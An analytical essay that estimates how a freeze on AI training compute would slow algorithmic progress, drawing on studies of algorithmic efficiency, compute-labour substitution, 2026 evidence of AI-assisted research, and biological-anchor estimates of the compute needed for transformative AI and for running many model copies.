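Suppose again that training compute grew 5× a year before the freeze and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute grew 15×. Afterwards only algorithms contribute, and the logarithmic model gives:

**share of the old pace = ln(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) / ln 15**

| Algorithmic progress after the freeze | Share of the old pace | Time to make one old year's progress | Years behind the old trend after five years | METR horizon doubles every (3.5 months before) |
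|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 15% | 6.7 years | 4.3 | 23 months |
| 3× a year | 41% | 2.5 years | 3.0 | 9 months |
| 6× a year | 66% | 1.5 years | 1.7 | 5 months |

Algorithms would have to improve 15× a year to fully offset the lack of growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.5 times their previous pace.

The last row applies if algorithmic progress has sped up to 6× a year. If algorithms had been improving 6× a year all along, the old trend would have been steeper, and 6× a year would be only 53% of it.

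### Where the 3× comes from

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute newer models need for the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

The 3× for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8× a year. After a later update, the 95% range is 1.5× to 64×. Whitfill and colleagues instead estimated the growth in effective compute implied by the growth of METR's time horizon, then subtracted the growth in training compute. This gave 3.5×, with a range of about 2× to 37×.

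The main method in Ho and colleagues' benchmark study gives a higher estimate of 6×, and Ho's best guess is now 10×. Estimates are often close to 3× partly because many later calculations borrow the 2024 figure.

The simplest method is to compare the compute used by two equally capable models, but this can produce absurd results. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid this problem but need their own assumptions. The 2024 model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

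### The case that algorithms need growing compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and found that most contributed less than a 2× gain. They then trained Transformers and the older LSTMs at several sizes and extrapolated the difference to 2023 compute levels.

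| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total gain is 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the top two rows account for 88% of it, and both of those gains increase with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout would have gained perhaps 20×, or 1.3× a year.

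This also means that measured progress can continue without new inventions. The efficiency of sparse Transformers relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year as developers scale them up, although they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. If compute were fixed, that yearly growth would fall to zero.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with two formulas, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

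**capability = A × T**

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

Better algorithms always help under the first formula. Under the second, which is a deliberately extreme case, they help only until A reaches T, and then capability stays at T² until compute grows again.

New methods also need testing, and small-scale tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that excels in large runs may look mediocre in small ones, so researchers short of compute might never discover it.

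However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also did not test reinforcement learning or better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that allowing for changes in how steeply loss falls with scale made almost no difference to its fit.

### The case that they do not

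Some measurements show substantial progress without larger training runs. Patel and Han's experiments, all at 10¹⁹ FLOP, implied progress of 1.9× a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year, at a scale far below the frontier. They also suggest that researchers have favoured methods that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger. If researchers expected compute to stay fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

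The experiments behind published methods have used surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or on no more than eight H100s.

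Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required is growing about 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, using hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frozen stock of 42 million. It would not need as much compute as one of today's largest runs until about 2037.

But Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers. That leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies keep secret. The omitted work probably used a lot of compute, since final training runs take only a minority of developers' R&D compute.

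A freeze would also free up some chips for experiments. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips for one enormous training run and 20% for experiments. When the run ends, no larger one is possible, so the developer could move those chips to experiments, which would then have four times as many as before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with their parameter values, this would eventually make algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. That is a little over a year of progress at 3× a year, and it is a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Customers would also want to use the chips, so experiments might not get all of them.

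### If research effort stops growing

Developers made their past progress with rapidly growing resources. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both research staff and experimental compute at the leading companies have grown roughly 3× a year, about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. They infer a "return to research" of about 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

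In the simplest model with this return, constant effort adds a constant amount of efficiency each year. If efficiency is 1 when the freeze begins and is initially growing at a rate of 3× a year, it rises by 1.1 every year, to 2.1, 3.2, 4.3 and so on. The percentage gain therefore shrinks each year.

AI systems could slow this decline, because better models make researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the process would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the recent past is 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 on the index. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect is getting stronger.

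The last column below adds feedback of that strength to the same simple model.

| Year after the freeze | Gain with constant research effort | Gain with AI feedback at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 5 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Average over five years | 1.5× | 1.8× |

If neither researchers nor chips increase, this model gives progress of about 1.5× a year, so assuming that rate may be less pessimistic than it looks. To sustain 3× a year, developers would need much stronger feedback from AI, or far more researchers who could make progress with the same chips.

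### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

How fast AI would improve with fixed compute depends partly on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the most cost-effective ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A taxi company gains little from extra drivers without extra cars, so its elasticity is close to zero. If the elasticity is above 1, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one, but if it is below 1, output eventually reaches a ceiling however much of the plentiful input is added.

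In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling for AI research. The standard formula is

**speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

where the elasticity equals 1 / (1 − ρ). The halves are an assumption that the two inputs matter equally. With compute fixed and unlimited AI researchers, progress could speed up by at most these factors:

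| ρ | Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

After a freeze, developers would need research to progress only about 2.5× as fast to keep capability on its old trend. By this formula, that takes about ten times as much research labour at an elasticity of 0.71 and about seven times as much at 0.83. At 0.50, no amount of extra labour would be enough. The formula gives only the initial speed, which becomes harder to sustain as researchers use up the easier ideas.

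Estimates from the wider economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Davidson thinks that AI research is more flexible and that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. AIs doing research could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while the economic estimates cover only extra workers. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson argues that research would have slowed already if it depended on experiments close to the size of the largest runs, because final runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. He still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

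*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour could readily replace compute. But with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

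The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and both estimates rely on an assumption, made for lack of better figures, that every company always used the same ratio of research compute to training compute. This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because a constant ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Ho and Whitfill take a middle position in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They set the elasticity at 1 and give compute two-thirds of the weight. These assumptions cut the return to extra research labour about threefold, to well below the level at which AI could sustain its own acceleration.

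### The evidence from 2026

AI agents already do a large amount of research work. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). The company says its agents can now complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced person several days. Their abilities are uneven, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that in developers' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

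Running the agents takes chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They think developers probably still spend little on running agents compared with staff and experiments. After a freeze, the agents and their experiments would compete for the same chips.

It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research need not have sped up as much, because other parts of the work can hold it back. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and framing, among other things, of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. In a METR test described by Cunningham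 and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on each attempt.

The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

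Taken at face value, this doubling of the pace means that effective compute grows 225× a year (15 squared) instead of 15×. If growth in training compute still supplies 5× of that, algorithms supply the other 45×. If algorithms kept improving at that rate with no new chips, AI would improve 1.4 times as fast as it did before the acceleration, and only 30% slower than the new pace.

There are good reasons to doubt that they would. Reinforcement learning works best on well-specified tasks, so progress on other tasks may have been slower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also adding chips quickly throughout, which let their agents run more experiments every month.

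## Would a fixed ceiling on compute fall short of what transformative AI needs?

A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about what the leading American developers could reach together, is below most published estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI. But those estimates span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and what AI achieved in 2026 makes the highest ones look implausible. Better algorithms would also keep lowering the requirement, so a ceiling might only delay transformative AI. Once transformative AI arrived, the ceiling would limit how many copies of it could work at once.

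### What counts as transformative

The most influential estimate, from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is for a "transformative model", which Epoch AI explains as a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra has in mind economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its abilities, as AI that could readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using it and could make the changes needed to do so within a year. Davidson distinguishes this from being able to *automate* the tasks, which also requires running enough copies to replace the people who do them now. A narrower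 definition of transformative AI counts only systems that can do all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

AI could meet some of these definitions but not others. Proving famous theorems would not be enough to meet any of them. AI could also pass Davidson's test for AGI while a shortage of chips kept economic growth close to normal.

### Biological anchors

Researchers have long used the brain to guess how much computing power AI needs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second in 1988 and predicted AGI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed for training, using this formula for most of the anchors:

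**training compute = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person would in one second. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, where α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning a profession.

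The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. In one simple model, 80% of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, 80% of the rest goes to skills with slightly longer ones, and so on, which gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the effective horizon is 4.4 years.

Two of the anchors skip the formula and count the brain's computation directly:

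- **Lifetime:** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than children do.
- **Evolution:** About 10²¹ worm-like animals, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The table gives each anchor's median and the probability Cotra assigned to that anchor. The 2026 column assumes algorithms have improved 3× a year for six years, which divides each requirement by 3⁶, or 729.

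| Anchor | Basis | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | FLOP with 2026 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human's learning up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³¹ | 30% |
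| Long horizon | Brain-like model, examples of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that transformative AI needs even more compute than the evolution anchor implies. The lifetime median is ten times the result of the calculation above, because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. If so little had been enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

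### Two other estimates

Davidson used the same probability distribution but added an earlier milestone. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, after training with 10³² FLOP, and all of them after 10³⁶ FLOP. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms. The gap between them could be one to eight orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI proposed a method in 2023 that needs no biology, called the direct approach. It asks how much compute would train a model whose writing nobody could tell from a human's:

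1. Choose the length of the text, such as a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens.
2. The model's loss minus E, the lowest loss possible, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a human and not the model wrote a text.
3. The judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100) to reach odds of 100 to 1. To keep the judge from reaching those odds, the model's loss must be within 4.6 / 10,000 of the minimum.
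4. A scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

Under the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted in 2022, the requirement is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP if the judge is ideal. People are worse judges, and if they need ten times as much text as an ideal judge, the requirement falls to 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If they need a hundred times as much, it falls to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These figures assume 2022 algorithms, so four years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would divide them by 81.

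The result is best read as an upper limit, because a model could do a scientist's work without writing exactly like one. It is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the length of text. Each tenfold increase multiplies the compute by about three million, so the method can support almost any conclusion about a ceiling.

### Comparing a ceiling with the estimates

A ceiling can be compared with an estimate only if both assume algorithms from the same year. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026 matches a run 729 times as large with 2020 algorithms, or 3.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and below those of all the others.

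Counting the anchors whose medians fall below a ceiling is too crude, because each anchor's distribution extends to both sides of its median. Cotra allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude either way in model size. In training compute, that error is almost twice as many orders of magnitude, because a larger model also needs more data. The table below therefore treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The last two columns show how much of Cotra's total distribution lies below each ceiling.

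| Algorithmic progress, 2020–2026 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms | Share below 5 × 10²⁸ | Share below 5 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 12% | 16% |
| 3× a year | 3.6 × 10³¹ | 24% | 31% |
| 10× a year | 5 × 10³⁴ | 47% | 55% |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters more than a tenfold change in the ceiling. Cotra assumed roughly 1.3× a year, based mainly on image-recognition models, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) identifies this assumption as the main reason Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks too late. It also describes John Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model using Epoch AI's figures for the growth of compute and algorithms, which moved the predicted date of AGI from 2043 to 2030.

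In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questions why Cotra's estimate of how far AI falls short of the brain should describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular. Cotra based the estimate partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If the result describes the algorithms of 2026 equally well, there is no reason to divide it by 729, and only about 9% of the distribution lies below 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

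By Davidson's best guesses, AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks would need 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 algorithms. That is 2.7 times the lower ceiling, a gap that algorithms improving 3× a year would close in 11 months. The higher ceiling is already enough. By the same guesses, AGI would need 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP, or 27,000 times the lower ceiling. Closing that gap would take about 9 years if algorithms improved 3× a year and 25 years if they improved 1.5× a year.

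### What the models of 2026 suggest

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent had scored 2.5% about a year earlier.

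If training compute has followed its trend, the largest runs behind such models used around 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Estimates for individual models are even rougher. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the figure for Google's Gemini Ultra could be wrong by a factor of five.

On these figures, the largest runs have used about 300 times the lifetime anchor's median compute, yet economic growth has not accelerated anything like tenfold. This suggests that the lifetime anchor is too low. The long-horizon and evolution anchors seem too high. The long-horizon anchor assumes that some crucial abilities require training on examples that last months or years, and the evolution anchor assumes that they require a search as wasteful as natural selection. But AI has reached the frontier of mathematics with about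 a thirty-billionth of the compute that the evolution anchor still requires after six years of algorithmic progress.

Alexander also doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, because most projects take less time or can be split into shorter parts. Employees often leave AI companies within a year or so, and others continue their work. By early 2026, AI agents could complete tasks that take people hours, and were close to completing tasks that take a full day. Cotra's horizon describes the examples used in training, not the tasks the finished model can do. But models learn largely from predicting the next token, so their success on longer tasks suggests that skills learned over short horizons transfer to longer ones. Cotra gave such transfer as a reason the short-horizon anchor might be right.

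The high anchors could still be accurate for abilities that mathematics does not test. Proofs suit reinforcement learning because they are easy to check, whereas a manager may wait a year to see whether a decision was good. Davidson expected AI to be far better at some tasks than others, so the last tasks might need thousands of times more compute than the first 20%. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match professionals on 59% of the freelance projects, which are shorter and better defined than most jobs.

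The next table follows Cotra in ruling out levels of compute that companies have already tried. It gives the chance that each ceiling would be enough, assuming that 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP was not enough in 2026. The last two columns use only the short and medium horizon anchors, weighted equally.

| Algorithms | Cotra's weights, 5 × 10²⁸ | Cotra's weights, 5 × 10²⁹ | Short and medium only, 5 × 10²⁸ | Short and medium only, 5 × 10²⁹ |
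|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | 8% | 16% | 14% | 29% |
| After 5 more years at 1.5× | 15% | 25% | 27% | 43% |
| After 5 more years at 3× | 29% | 39% | 50% | 64% |

The chance that the lower ceiling would be enough is small at first because it is only 11 times the size of today's largest runs, while the compute that transformative AI needs could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would help more than raising the ceiling tenfold. The percentages depend on the assumed bell curves and weights, so the differences between them are more informative than their exact values.

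### Is today's compute already enough?

Some forecasters expect transformative AI well below the ceiling. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the compute estimates for the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, the leading company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, adds another 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of mostly later-stage training, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. The total of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP would fit under the lower ceiling. Most of the later gains come from AI systems that improve algorithms, not from larger runs.

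Dean's forecast has been fairly accurate about hardware, predicting a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Its claims about algorithms are much more speculative. They depend on AI speeding up algorithmic research 50-fold by the third quarter of 2027 and 2,000-fold by the fourth, even though Dean expects a shortage of compute for experiments to become a bigger bottleneck.

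The human brain offers more general support for the view that existing compute is enough. Cotra estimates that a person learns a profession with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the lower ceiling. General intelligence can therefore develop with far less compute than the ceiling allows, at least in a brain that evolution has already shaped. But researchers may not find an equally efficient method soon, especially if they have too few chips for experiments.

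Davidson's best guess supports the opposite view, that AGI needs several orders of magnitude more compute than any frozen stock of chips could deliver. But a ceiling below the requirement would not make transformative AI impossible. Epoch AI points out that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so Cotra's estimate is a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Researchers might reach it by combining several specialised models or by letting a weaker model reason for longer. Davidson's model allows for the second route, but running the weaker model that way takes a great deal of compute.

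### How many copies could run?

Even if the ceiling allowed developers to train transformative AI, the same frozen stock of chips would have to run it. For a language model, the number of copies working at human speed is roughly

**copies = chips × peak speed × utilisation / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)**

because producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. Suppose that half of the stock, or 21 million H100-equivalents, runs the model. Dean assumes that OpenAI used 10% of its chips' peak speed when serving users in 2024, and takes human thinking to be about 10 words per second, treated here as 10 tokens. A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week, so it does the work of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

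| Model | Copies at human speed | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion active parameters | 105 million | 440 million |
| 4 trillion, as in Epoch AI's 23-site design | 26 million | 110 million |
| 21 trillion, a model without experts at the lower ceiling | 5 million | 21 million |
| Cotra's transformative model, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 210,000 | 900,000 |

The world has about 3.5 billion workers, and the 21-trillion-parameter model could supply labor equal to less than 1% of their working hours, far too little to automate 20% of cognitive work. It could still change science, because its 21 million copies would be more than twice the number of full-time researchers in the world. Owners would have to decide whether to use the copies for medicine, weapons, better algorithms or whatever paid most.

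Dean's scenario has many more copies. In early 2027, 300,000 copies run at 230 tokens per second each, on chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s. That equals about 7 million copies at human speed, using only 1% of today's chip stock. But the calculation relies on a specialised inference chip that Dean expected companies to introduce in 2027. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, each H100-equivalent would have to perform 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is more than a real H100 can do even with 8-bit numbers. After a cutoff, nobody could make the new chips in large numbers.

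Developers could also use algorithmic progress to run more copies. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then by the usual scaling rule the model can be about 1.7 times smaller each year. The number of copies could then grow 1.7× a year, or about 16-fold in five years, which would turn the 21 million worker-equivalents into more than 300 million. Developers could not use the same progress to make the model more capable.

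Davidson found that the compute for running AI rarely holds back automation, but in that model the world keeps making more and better chips. With a fixed stock of chips, compute could become the main limit on AI's economic effect. Even unlimited AGI would need machines, buildings and equipment to work with, and Davidson's "wild guess" is that without more of them, it would increase the world's output only about sixfold. AI limited to a few million copies would add much less, and might never produce the growth that Cotra's definition requires.
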